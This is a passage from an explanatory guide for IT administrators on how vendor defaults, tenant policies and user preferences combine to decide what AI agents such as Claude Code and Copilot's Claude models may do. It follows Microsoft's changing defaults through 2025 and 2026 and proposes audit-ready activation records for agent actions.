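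The administrator can fix this by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to "merge" in the console. Putting the setting in the file would not work, because a lower-ranked source cannot make Claude Code merge it with a higher-ranked one. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how Claude Code then combines each kind of key.

| Kind of key | Example | How Claude Code combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Most lists | Forbidden files, permitted actions | Joined lists |
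| Locks | Ban on skipping permission prompts | Strictest value |
| Lists that limit choice | Allowed models | Ordered override, taking one whole list |
| Keys tied to the top source | Default permission mode | First source only |
| Most other keys | Transcript retention | Ordered override |

Both the payroll rule and the retention period now apply. But Claude Code also adds permissions from lower-ranked sources, so Anthropic advises using "merge" only when administrators control all those sources.

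Adding a restriction can also remove others. The Claude Desktop app can pass Claude Code limits such as which websites an agent may reach. By default, Claude Code ignores those limits once any source of administrator settings is present. Anthropic warns that if a company deploys its first managed setting to block local coding sessions, the desktop app's limits stop applying.

### Tools that show where a value came from

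The `/status` command lists the files that Claude Code loaded, but not which file supplied each value. If it lists several, a developer has to open them and apply the precedence rules by hand. Other software automates more of this process.

In Windows, the `gpresult` command reports the Resultant Set of Policy, the combined result of Group Policy for a particular user and computer. A detailed report names the winning policy object for each setting. However, some programs enforce a policy only by hiding a button, so the report isn't proof that the program prevented the action.

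Google Chrome has a policy page that shows each policy's value and source, whether it applies to the user or the machine, and whether it is mandatory or recommended. Users can change a recommended value but not a mandatory one. The page also shows values that were overridden by a conflicting value.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, records which person or program manages each field of a configuration. With server-side apply, someone who tries to change a field that another manager owns gets an error and has to force the change, so they discover the disagreement before the new value takes effect. But the manager's name is only a label that the client software supplies, so it is weak evidence of who made the change.

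| Tool | Source of each value | Values that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's `/status` | No, only the sources loaded or skipped | No |
| Group Policy report | Yes, the winning policy object | Only in a separate Windows console |
| Chrome's policy page | Yes | Yes, where values conflict |
| Kubernetes field ownership | Yes, the field's manager | No, only the current value |

Of these, Chrome's page comes closest to what Tomas needs for Ruth's assistant. If the assistant had a similar page, he could see that the firm had set no value for file actions and that they were on because of the vendor's default.

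### When the software cannot fetch a policy

A resolution rule can use only the values that reach the software. Claude Code fetches the console's policy when it starts and checks for changes every hour. If the fetch fails, it normally uses the copy from its last successful fetch, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*. So if an administrator turns a setting off in the morning, a laptop that has been offline since the day before may not apply the change.

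A new laptop has no saved copy of the policy. If a developer signs in as Claude Code starts, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy. Otherwise, it normally opens the session while still fetching the policy, so the console's restrictions don't apply for a short period. If the fetch fails, the session continues without those restrictions and shows a warning, though policies stored on the machine still apply.

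Under "first-wins", the rule in effect can change although nobody has changed a setting. If a new laptop with the payroll file cannot reach the console, the file becomes the highest-ranked source, and Claude Code applies the payroll rule. Once the laptop fetches the console's policy, that policy replaces the file and the payroll rule stops applying.

Organisations can require a fresh policy with the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting. Claude Code then exits if it cannot fetch one, so developers cannot use it while Anthropic's servers are unreachable. The console cannot deliver this setting before the first fetch, so the administrator has to put it on the laptop itself to cover the first session.

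A damaged policy can have a different effect from a missing one. Claude Code now won't start if a managed settings file isn't valid JSON. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, it would report the file and continue with the other sources, so an investigator needs to know which version of Claude Code was running.

If the operating system denies access to the policy file and no other administrator source supplies a policy, Claude Code starts without one. An administrator who makes the file unreadable to ordinary users to protect it can therefore disable the policy.

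Claude Code handles some smaller errors more cautiously. If it cannot read the list of forbidden actions, it does not apply the list of permitted ones either, so the permissions never take effect without their limits. An administrator can run `claude doctor` on a particular machine to see whether the fetch of the console's policy succeeded, failed or never took place, and whether a saved copy is in use.

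### What speaks for each rule

Ordered override with the tenant first gives the firm central control and is easy to explain, because Tomas can tell Ruth that the firm's setting overrides hers. But she cannot opt out of an agent the firm has turned on. Putting the user first gives her that choice, but the firm then needs a separate lock if it wants to forbid anything.

"Any off wins" lets either party refuse, which suits an agent that can move other people's files. But the firm can no longer guarantee that a feature is available, and support staff may have to check every layer to find out why it is missing. The rule is less safe if the software ignores missing values, because a lost "off" then has no effect. Counting unset as off, as GitHub does for semantic indexing, prevents this, but the feature then stays off until every party has enabled it.

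"Any on wins" leaves more room for local choice. Leila keeps a tool that Web relies on even though Payments doesn't want it, but it's then harder to hold Payments responsible for what the agent does. This is more tolerable within one enterprise because its administrators can still turn the feature off for everyone. Separate enterprises have no common administrator, which may be why GitHub usually applies the most restrictive policy between them.

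The strictest-value rule has much the same advantages as "any off wins", but it works only if the values have a clear order, as "accept", "hold" and "refuse" do. Two lists of allowed models may not have one. Joined lists let a security team and a department each maintain their own rules, but neither can remove the other's entries by editing its own list.

The first-source-only rule is the easiest to explain because only one policy applies. It also prevents a forgotten file from adding permissions. But one unrelated setting in a higher-ranked source can cause a whole lower-ranked policy to be ignored, as happened with the payroll rule. An administrator who keeps Claude Code's default should therefore put the complete policy in every source, so that the payroll rule applies whichever source Claude Code selects.

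## Managing changes to defaults and policies

Even if Tomas lists every setting and works out which value takes effect, his answer may be wrong a month later because the vendor has changed a default that the firm relies on. The firm's own change log won't include the vendor's change.

The switch for Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft Copilot is a well-documented example. Since September 2025, Microsoft has introduced the switch, replaced it, added a narrower version alongside it and announced that it will reverse the default in Europe.

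### Claude in Copilot, September 2025 to December 2026

Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot on 24 September 2025, in Copilot Studio and in Researcher, an agent that compiles reports from the web and the user's work files. Users could access it only if an administrator opted in. Microsoft (2025) stated that the models ran outside its environments and under Anthropic's terms of service. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, Microsoft warned at the time that its customer agreements, data-residency commitments and audit requirements did not apply to Claude.

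On 8 December 2025 Microsoft began adding a second switch, under which Anthropic would work as Microsoft's subprocessor and Microsoft's own data protection terms would cover the use of Claude. Microsoft turned the switch on by default for most commercial tenants and off for those in the EU, EFTA and the UK. According to itelio's *Coming Soon*, which reproduces the notice, the new arrangement was to start on 7 January 2026, but administrators could opt out immediately. They had at most thirty days, over the Christmas holidays, to do so before it started, and some had less because the switch did not reach every tenant on the first day.

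From 7 January, Claude was on by default in an American tenant whose administrator had never opened the page, but a particular user might not have been able to choose it until later. Microsoft expected to finish adding Claude to Researcher by the end of January, then reported that the work was taking longer, and in March moved the target to the end of that month. cloudscout.one's *Coming Soon* (2025) lists these revisions in its change history. An investigator who assumed that Ruth had Claude in Researcher from 7 January could be wrong by nearly three months.

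Administrators in Europe who had opted in during September had to opt in again because Microsoft deprecated the old switch in January and left the new one off for them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, whose author's own tenant was affected, considered this reasonable because the terms had changed. Microsoft shut the old switch down on 1 May 2026, and any tenant that had not enabled the new one lost access to the features that depended on it.

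The separate setting for Claude inside the Office apps has a default that depends on when the tenant was created. It reached existing European and UK tenants that spring. According to the notice that itelio reproduced, the setting was turned on for them from 4 May, as far as Anthropic's capacity allowed. At first it covered only Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. Nothing changed for tenants where the main switch was already on.

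On 30 April, four days before that date, Microsoft (2026) announced that users editing Word documents with Copilot would also be able to choose Claude. This feature was off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. In late May, an administrator in London who had changed no settings could therefore have had Claude on in Excel and off in Word. Anyone who had read only one of the two notices and assumed the same default applied to both apps would have been wrong.

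### What happens on 9 December 2026

Lamanna, who runs Copilot at Microsoft, announced on 5 November in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Microsoft would start processing Claude requests from EU and EFTA customers inside the EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process their data within the EU and EFTA. Lamanna described the setting for Claude models as off by default in the region and did not mention any plan to change that. Microsoft gave that plan in notices to administrators. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn the models on from 9 December for tenants that had made no selection.

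The change was still ahead when ChangePilot listed it on 2 December. Its effect depends on the value that a tenant has beforehand.

| Value before 9 December | Value afterwards |
|---|---|
| No selection | All users |
| No users | No users |
| Specific users and groups | The same users and groups |
| All users | All users |
| All users, but only in the Office apps | All users |

An explicit "No users" setting therefore survives. But an explicit choice lasts only while the vendor offers that option, and Microsoft is retiring the one in the last row, which confines Claude to the Office apps. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), an administrator who chose it as a cautious compromise will get the widest available setting unless they pick another one first.

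The change does not affect Anthropic's most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These have a separate switch, which stays off everywhere until an administrator opts in, because Anthropic retains data from them.

UK tenants follow the same timetable but are outside the EU Data Boundary, and ChangePilot found no announcement of an equivalent commitment for the UK. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026), citing a report in The Register, says Anthropic will process UK tenants' data in the United States. Microsoft had promised UK customers in-country processing for Copilot by the end of 2025, but Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026) noted in January that the promise excluded Claude.

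Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* gave the location of the processing as the reason Claude was off by default in all these countries. That reason stops applying to EU customers in December but still applies to UK customers, whose default changes anyway. Microsoft sent separate notices, MC1546438 for the EU and EFTA and MC1546435 for the UK, so a firm with tenants in both regions needs to read both.

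The next table follows three tenants, all created before 2026, whose administrators do nothing after the first row.

| Date | US tenant, never set | UK tenant, never set | UK tenant that opted in at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Off | Off | On, under Anthropic's terms |
| 7 January 2026 | On, as the rollout arrives | Off | New switch off, old one deprecated |
| 1 May 2026 | On | Off | Off |
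| 4 May 2026 | On | On in Excel and PowerPoint | On in Excel and PowerPoint |
| 9 December 2026 (planned) | On | On | On |

The bottom right cell is based on the assumption that Microsoft doesn't count the September consent as a selection on the new switch, which fits its request that these customers opt in again. If that assumption is right, one decision in 2025 will have led to four different outcomes.

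Ruth's firm has a tenant in each country and has never set the switch in either. When Tomas tested his inventory in the autumn, he correctly predicted that none of his four UK test accounts would see the Word agent. From 9 December, the licensed estimator probably will. Tomas may remember checking the page in January, seeing that Claude was off and closing it, satisfied, but Microsoft treats a setting that was checked and left unchanged the same as one nobody looked at.

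### SharePoint's agent scope

A setting's current value may not show whether an administrator chose it or left the default in place. For example, the SharePoint tenant setting `KnowledgeAgentScope` determines the sites where Copilot can work. Until June 2026 its default was `NoSites`, the same value an administrator would have seen after deliberately refusing the feature.

Microsoft planned to change the value to `AllSites` from the middle of that month, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites*. Users with a Copilot licence would then see a Copilot button on their SharePoint pages and libraries. Those with edit permission could ask Copilot to organise a library, build a site or update documents. For a firm like Ruth's, a request to organise a library is very close to the one that moved 212 files.

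Microsoft undertook to respect existing opt-outs, which left administrators to work out whether they had one. Topedia Blog advised anyone who had never changed the setting to enter the value it already had:

```powershell
Set-SPOTenant -KnowledgeAgentScope NoSites
```

This makes sense if Microsoft records that somebody set the value as well as the value itself, but the blog did not show that it does. The blog's other suggestion is to change the scope to `IncludeSelectedSites` and list one or two demonstration sites. This is easier to check because the new value is clearly different from the old default. The blog also recommended checking the setting again after the rollout began. Microsoft gave no end date for the rollout, so a firm has to rely on its own dated copies of the setting to know when its scope changed.

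### When "off" starts to cover less

In the SharePoint case, a stored value changes. Microsoft's handling of Researcher and Analyst, two agents included with a Copilot licence, was harder to notice because no stored value changed.

Before December 2025, an administrator who set agent access to "No users" also removed access to Researcher and Analyst. On 12 November, Microsoft announced that the setting would no longer control access to these two agents, and the change began to reach tenants on 15 December. Licensed users could then open both from the tools menu in Copilot Chat, even where the administrator had disabled agents for everyone. The two agents did disappear from the side menu for those users, so an administrator who checked only the side menu could conclude that the old policy still worked.

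Administrators could still block each agent individually in the agent inventory, and Microsoft left these existing blocks in force. A firm that wanted to keep its old policy therefore had to add two blocks. Microsoft cited customer feedback as its reason and described the agents as part of Copilot's core experience.

This weakens the usual advice to set everything explicitly. The "No users" value was explicit and Microsoft never altered it, but it stopped doing part of what the administrator had chosen it for. A comparison of the settings before and after 15 December would show no difference. An administrator could discover the change only by reading the notice or by signing in as an affected user and trying to open Researcher. The notice expired on 14 February 2026, so an administrator hired after that would not have found it among the active messages.

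### The argument over enabling by default

Microsoft's case rests mainly on choice. Lamanna argues that the best model for a task can change, that customers benefit from having several models in one product under the same commitments, and that administrators still decide who may use them. A more practical argument is that some features, including the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, need Claude, so customers whose administrators never open the settings page would go without them.

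Some independent administrators agree with much of this. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros complained that Microsoft had communicated the first release badly and seemed to have rushed it. But the publication welcomed the choice of models, preferred Claude's output to ChatGPT's, and planned to turn on the new switch as soon as it arrived.

The objection is that the default also determines where a company's data goes. Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, warned in January that enabling Claude by default could be a risk for customers with regulatory or data-residency requirements, because the data still goes to Anthropic's data centres even though Microsoft's safeguards now apply. Microsoft also has its own interest in adding the models. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, lists reduced dependence on OpenAI among Microsoft's reasons.

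The vendor's arguments support offering Claude more strongly than they support turning it on for customers who haven't made a choice. They are strongest for EU customers in December, whose data will stay inside a boundary they have already accepted, and weakest for UK customers, whose data a new company will process in another country if nobody changes the setting.

Neither Microsoft's announcements nor its critics give figures for how many administrators leave such settings alone because they agree with the default, and how many have never seen them. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, cites Microsoft's count of more than 30 million paid Copilot users, about 6.75 per cent of Microsoft 365 users. Even a small share of tenants with unset settings could therefore include many people, but the count doesn't show what that share is.

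### Watching for notices

A firm can act before a change only if someone there knows it is coming. For Microsoft 365, the main channel is the Message Center, and more than one person at the firm should read it. Customers can also subscribe to updates to Microsoft's list of subprocessors, which is useful because a new data processor can appear there without any mention of a switch.

Redmond, who writes for administrators, finds it hard to keep track of everything Microsoft pushes out to tenants. Services such as ChangePilot sort the notices and pick out those with deadlines. ChangePilot lists the end of January 2027 as the date when Copilot will make Cowork, Code and Autopilot visible to licensed users. Tomas can put that date in his calendar now and decide beforehand how the firm will handle access requests.

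Blog posts and product announcements are a poor way to track changes to defaults and policies. A European administrator who read only Lamanna's 5 November post would have believed that Claude would stay off.

The firm should save each notice on the day it arrives and again whenever the vendor updates it. Microsoft rewrites its notices, sometimes in ways that matter. cloudscout.one's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* preserves wording from April 2026 according to which Claude was not available at all in the EU, EFTA and the UK. The same text also explained how administrators in regions with the switch off could opt in. By the end of that month, the summary in cloudscout.one's *Anthropic Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* referred only to regional opt-in requirements. An administrator who did nothing because the first version ruled the models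 out had a good reason at the time, but would need a dated copy to prove it.

Tracking sites help with this, but some add their own commentary. On cloudscout.one, for example, the sections about risks and effects are labeled as AI-generated and requiring review by readers. Tomas should keep the vendor's wording and leave the commentary out of the file.

### From notice to decision

Each setting in the inventory needs a named owner, and a deputy to cover holidays. The owner doesn't have to be the person who changes the setting. Tomas can change the Claude switch, but whoever is responsible for data protection decides whether an American company may process the firm's drawings. Without a named owner, each can reasonably assume the other has dealt with it.

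The owner first decides whether the firm needs an explicit value. It usually does if the setting lets an agent change or send things, passes data to another company, or spends money. For a setting that only moves a button, the vendor's default is normally enough. Since the inventory records which values are unset, the owner can review only those.

Suppose Tomas reads the UK notice in the middle of November. The firm's data protection lead, Amina, finds that two public-sector clients require their drawings to stay in the UK. She decides on "No users" for the UK tenant. For the American tenant she chooses "All users", which is the value it already has by default, because she wants the firm's own decision to stand if Microsoft changes its mind. The managing director approves both. Tomas then writes down the reason:

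> Claude is off in the UK tenant because two clients require UK processing, which Microsoft does not offer for Claude. This setting is due for review if Microsoft announces UK processing for Claude or if both clients' contracts end.

The last sentence is the most useful part because the next administrator can see from it when the decision no longer applies, and doesn't have to guess whether it is safe to undo. The other fields such an entry needs belong with the activation record.

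Tomas should make the change well before the deadline. Berry (2026) notes that a change to the Anthropic setting can take several hours to take effect, and other administrators have waited a full day. The ninth of December is a Wednesday, so Monday is a sensible last date, which leaves Tuesday for testing.

If the product allows it, he can try a new value on a few people before changing the setting for everyone. The Claude switch has a "Specific users and groups" option that he can use for a pilot. He can then check the result with the test accounts from his inventory. In the UK tenant, the licensed estimator's account should not see the Word agent, and Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint should no longer offer Claude, which may have been on in those apps since May. He repeats the test on 10 December to confirm that Microsoft respected his choice.

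### Comparing snapshots

A configuration snapshot is a dated copy of all the relevant settings. Comparing two snapshots reveals drift, which is any difference that didn't come from an approved change. A script can run the command for SharePoint's scope every night and save the result. Scripts can't read most Copilot settings this way, so Tomas has to copy them by hand, perhaps once a month and on the days before and after any date in a vendor's notice.

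The table shows what a UK firm might find if it took snapshots but had made only one choice, to give nobody access to agents.

| Setting | Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agent scope | `NoSites`, 1 June 2026 | `AllSites`, 1 July 2026 | Change of default, or a colleague |
| Claude models | No selection, 8 December 2026 | All users, 10 December 2026 | Change of default |
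| Access to agents | No users, 1 December 2025 | No users, 5 January 2026 | Nothing to explain |

In the first row, the snapshots narrow the date of the change to one month, but they don't identify who made it. Tomas would have to compare them with the vendor's notice and the log of administrators' actions, since a colleague could have switched the scope that month. Nightly snapshots would narrow the date to a day.

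The second row works only if the earlier snapshot records "no selection". If Tomas had written "off", the later snapshot would make it look as if Microsoft had overridden a decision the firm never made. If the page doesn't distinguish the two states, he should write "off, not known whether anyone chose it".

Snapshots miss the change in the third row, where Researcher became available to those users between the two dates. To catch a change like this, the firm has to repeat a few tests with each snapshot and save the results alongside it. Checking one account that should have no agents, and trying once to open each agent the firm cares about, would have been enough.

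### Keeping a way back

Every planned change should specify a value to return to, and somebody should check that the value will still exist. A firm that confines Claude to the Office apps today can't return to that setting after 9 December. The nearest replacement is "Specific users and groups", which limits who can use Claude but not in which apps. It may suit a firm that wanted a small trial, but not one that wanted to keep Claude out of mail and chats.

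Reversing a change can also remove tools that people have started to rely on. Administrators can turn Claude off at any time after 9 December, but the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents stop working without it. If the firm waits until February, Ruth may have built her weekly report around one of them. The delay of several hours also applies to turning Claude off, so an administrator who does this during an incident should not assume that the agent stops at once. Files that an agent has already moved stay where they are, and Anthropic has already processed whatever users sent it.

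### What explicit values cost

Tomas could set an explicit value for every switch to protect the firm from other people's decisions, but he would then have to keep making those decisions himself.

GitHub, for example, is withdrawing ten AI models from Copilot in stages, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* (2026). Three went on 16 November, six go on 14 December and the last goes on 18 December. The replacements turn on by default, so most companies need to do nothing. Administrators who turned off default enablement have to approve the replacements themselves. If one of them has left the company or forgotten the setting, developers could lose their usual models without getting replacements.

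The reason for a setting can also become outdated. Suppose a German firm chose "No users" in January because Claude requests left the EU Data Boundary. Once Microsoft has moved the processing inside the boundary, that reason no longer holds, but Microsoft will keep respecting the firm's choice indefinitely and the firm's staff will go without the models. This protection makes an explicit value attractive before 9 December, but it also makes the setting easy to neglect afterwards.

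Explicitly fixing a value can do the most harm with security settings. For example, Microsoft's change to sign-in methods in Entra did not apply to tenants with an explicit value. If a vendor changes its default to move customers to a safer method, those who fixed the old value keep it until an administrator notices. A vendor also sees attacks across all its customers and can react to them faster than Tomas can.

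Any change can also break something, as happened with the payroll rule in Claude Code. That risk is more a reason to test changes and make them one setting at a time than to leave everything unset. How much weight it deserves depends on how often such changes go wrong, which we can't tell from one example.

Tomas can reasonably set the values himself for settings that give an agent more reach, and review them at least twice a year, or sooner if the condition in the recorded reason is met. He can leave settings that protect accounts to the vendor, provided he records that he did so deliberately and keeps reading the notices.

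## Deciding what an activation record must contain

Tomas's note about the Claude switch records why the firm chose a value. After an incident, he also has to show which values applied when an agent acted. He needs an activation record for this, which is a log entry containing the effective setting, each layer's value and its origin, and the rule that combined the values.

The best way to choose the fields in an activation record is to start with the questions an investigator will ask. Every extra field adds cost and exposes data about staff, but nobody can later fill in a field the software never saved.

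### From questions to fields

| Question | Fields that answer it | Problem if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which request was this? | Time, tenant, user, agent and version, action requested | Two versions of an agent can have different defaults |
| Could the agent act? | Effective setting for each condition | The investigator has to work it out from later settings |
| Whose value decided it? | Value of every layer, including "unset" | A default looks the same as a choice |
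| Who chose that value, and when? | Account and date for each value | An old choice looks like a recent one |
| How did the software combine the layers? | Rule and its version | The same values can give "on" under one rule and "off" under another |
| Had the feature reached this tenant? | Rollout state | Two colleagues with the same settings get unexplained results |
| Did the user agree? | What the prompt covered, and the answer | One click could stand for one file or for hundreds |
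| Why did someone change the setting? | Link to the change ticket | The reason depends on memory |
| What did the agent then do? | Link to the action log | A permitted action looks like a completed one |

Besides "on", "off" and "unset", a layer's value needs the options "unknown", for when the software could not read the layer, and "not applicable", for when the party has no control over the setting. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a permission-checking service for agents that makes a similar distinction. If the service goes ahead without some of its data, it marks the affected rules as not evaluated, so nobody can mistake them for rules that the request passed.

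The rule needs a stable name as well as a version. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a system can treat one rule as several if the version number rises with every textual edit. A vendor should change the number only for edits that could alter a result, and keep it when correcting a spelling mistake.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires a grant from a separate authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment. The server's complete log contains no such grant, so the email broke the policy despite the confirmation. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface logged a click under somebody's account. Ruth's record should therefore state what the prompt listed and what her answer covered.

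### A complete record for Ruth's request

The record below uses invented names and dates. The vendor's software writes it after Ruth answers the prompt and before the assistant moves the first file.

```json
{
  "record_id": "act-0031",
  "time": "2026-10-14T15:42:07+01:00",
  "written_by": "vendor-policy-service",
  "written_when": "before_action",
  "tenant": "building-firm-uk",
  "user": "ruth",
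  "agent": { "name": "office-assistant", "version": "4.2.1" },
  "request": {
    "id": "req-8841",
    "trigger": "typed_by_user",
    "action": "move_files",
    "target": "harbour-road-shared-folder",
    "items_planned": 212
  },
  "licence": { "value": "assigned", "set_by": "tomas", "set_at": "2026-04-13" },
  "settings": [
    {
      "name": "assistant_access",
      "effective": "on",
      "decided_by": "tenant",
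      "tenant": { "value": "on", "group": "estimating", "set_by": "tomas",
                  "set_at": "2026-04-13", "ticket": "CHG-118" },
      "user": { "value": "not_applicable" },
      "vendor": { "value": "off", "set_at": "2026-03-02" }
    },
    {
      "name": "file_actions",
      "effective": "on",
      "decided_by": "vendor",
      "tenant": { "value": "unset" },
      "user": { "value": "not_applicable" },
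      "vendor": { "value": "on", "set_at": "2026-08-03", "notice": "VN-2207" }
    },
    {
      "name": "shared_folders",
      "effective": "on",
      "decided_by": "vendor",
      "tenant": { "value": "not_applicable" },
      "user": { "value": "unset" },
      "vendor": { "value": "on", "set_at": "2026-08-03", "notice": "VN-2207" }
    }
  ],
  "rule": { "name": "tenant-then-user-then-default", "version": "3" },
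  "rollout": { "feature": "file_actions", "state": "released",
               "reached_tenant": "2026-08-17" },
  "approval": {
    "prompt_listed": "212 files",
    "answer": "approve_and_skip_similar",
    "covers": "this_conversation",
    "by": "ruth",
    "at": "2026-10-14T15:41:58+01:00"
  },
  "outcome": "allowed",
  "action_log": "file-log/req-8841",
  "previous_hash": "5b1e...c04a"
}
```

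All three settings are on, two of them by the vendor's default. Tomas turned on the other when he gave the estimators access on 13 April. That was sixteen weeks before the vendor introduced file actions, so ticket CHG-118 approved a product that only drafted text.

Only the vendor's software can write the whole record, because customers cannot see the rollout state and often don't know the rule. The proposed standards would not require the vendor to write it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) drafts a common log format with twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the outcome and whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action. No mandatory or optional field is meant for layers of settings, though a vendor could add them to the open-ended "action detail" field. A draft at the IETF, the body that develops many internet standards, summarises another proposal's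 minimum list for agent logs. That list includes the agent, the person it acts for, the action and the authorisation decision, but not the settings behind the decision.

### Decision logs in Open Policy Agent

Some software already keeps similar records. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine, a program that other software queries before allowing a request. OPA's *Decision Logs* gives the example of a program that checks whether someone may read the page `/salary/bob`. OPA logs a unique number for the decision, the policy it applied, the details of the request, the answer, the time and the revision of the policy package in force. It can also list the rules that succeeded. If a policy depends on something that may change, such as a reply from another website, OPA can save the reply so that an investigator can replay the decision later.

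A firm that builds its own agent could write the precedence rule as an OPA policy and send OPA the vendor, tenant and user values with each request. The log would then contain each layer's value, the rule's revision and the result. The firm would still have to record who set each value and when. Tomas can't do this for the assistant Ruth uses, because the vendor's software combines the settings before he sees the result.

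OPA's logs can also have gaps. Administrators can limit how many events OPA keeps per second, and it drops any above the limit. Shaw notes that it also drops the oldest events when its memory buffer fills. Administrators can also write rules that leave out whole kinds of decision, such as every request OPA allowed. That rule would save space, but it would have removed the entry for Ruth's request.

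### Testing the fields against *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions and give two metrics for each. The table applies these metrics to the building firm's original log, which has one entry per moved file and no activation record. It assumes that the work had four phases (request, plan, approval and moving), that the first three took one step each, and that the firm has four rules about agents, one of which depends on where a setting came from. The chain of responsibility runs from the assistant back through Ruth and Tomas to the vendor.

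| Dimension | Metrics | Result for the original log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage: share of relevant actions in the log. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields saved | 212 of 212 moves; 5 of 5 fields |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phase coverage: share of phases in the log. Gap burden: amount of activity in the missing phases | 1 of 4 phases; 3 steps missing |
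| Policy checkability | Decidability rate: share of rules that the log can settle. Detection latency: time from a violation until the log can show it | 3 of 4 rules; no latency for the fourth, which the log can't settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Completeness: share of actions with the full chain. Chain depth: average number of links recovered | 0 of 212 moves; 2 of 4 links |
| Evidence integrity | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3. Time needed to verify it | 0 if staff can edit the log; nothing to verify |

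Someone who checked only the first row would call the log perfect. Nian and colleagues define a system as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the organisation chooses. They give no guidance on how to set them, so two firms could reach opposite conclusions from the same log.

The paper's proposition about missing fields, which covers any policy that a machine can check, explains why the fourth rule is "undecidable" in the paper's terms. No entry records the origin of a setting, and more entries of the same kind cannot make up for the missing field.

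Suppose the firm requires an administrator to decide on every setting that sends data to another company. A script saves the value of the UK tenant's Claude switch each night, but writes "off" both when somebody chose "off" and when the setting is unset. After a year the firm has 365 entries that all read "off", and it cannot tell from them whether anyone made the decision its policy requires.

A lemma in Zhao leads to the same result by comparing two possible histories. In one, Tomas chose "No users" in January. In the other, nobody ever opened the page. The script writes the same 365 entries in both, so any method that uses only those entries must give the same verdict for both, and a definite verdict would be wrong for one. Another year of entries would not help, but the two histories could be distinguished if the script wrote "unset" where it applied.

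With the full activation record, the firm can also apply its rule that agents may change shared files only where an administrator has explicitly allowed it. The tenant value for file actions was "unset", so no administrator had allowed the move and it broke the rule.

A missing record is different from a record of "unset". Zhao describes a server log that a firm lost while moving its storage. The log might have contained the approval the auditor was looking for, so its absence doesn't prove a violation. If the software cannot read the tenant's policy, it should write "unknown", because "unset" would mean that nobody had made a choice, which the software cannot verify.

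### The evidence behind the framework

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools they built themselves. They have not yet fully audited a working system.

For the first, Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them critical, and 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They infer that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the scan didn't measure the quality of any logs, including logs of settings. None of the six projects is a commercial cloud suite with tenants and administrators. Automated findings also need checking. When the researchers scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version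 of the tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

The second result suggests that checking and recording every action is practical. A program called Aegis intercepts each action before it happens, examines its details, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. The measured delays don't include the time needed to fetch and combine a vendor default, a tenant policy and a user preference.

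The third result, a method called implicit execution tracing, applies when logs have disappeared. As each agent writes, the method adds a distinct, faint statistical pattern to its choice of words. An auditor with the right keys can then estimate which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level attribution was only 22 to 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods.

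This could help show which of several agents wrote a report, but not who configured them. A setting that nobody changed produces no text to analyse. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that later analysis cannot recover a field if the software omitted it and it left no other trace.

### Append-only, hash-chained and signed records

After an incident, both the vendor and the administrator may have reasons to want the activation record changed. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such tampering on four levels. At level 0, people can change entries without leaving a trace.

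At level 1, the log is append-only, meaning the storage accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be deleted or reordered. This prevents a colleague from cleaning up the log later. However, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an organisation running its own append-only log still has to be trusted, since it controls the storage.

Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code that works as a fingerprint. Changing one character gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to produce another text with the same code. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the chaining of hashes to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents. It works as follows:

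1. The software starts with a fixed value, `h(0)`.
2. It puts `h(0)` in front of the first record, hashes the two together and saves the result as `h(1)`.
3. It does the same for each later record, using the hash before it: `h(i) = SHA-256(h(i-1) + record i)`. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and the plus sign means joining the texts.
4. To verify the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from the beginning and compares each result with the saved hash.

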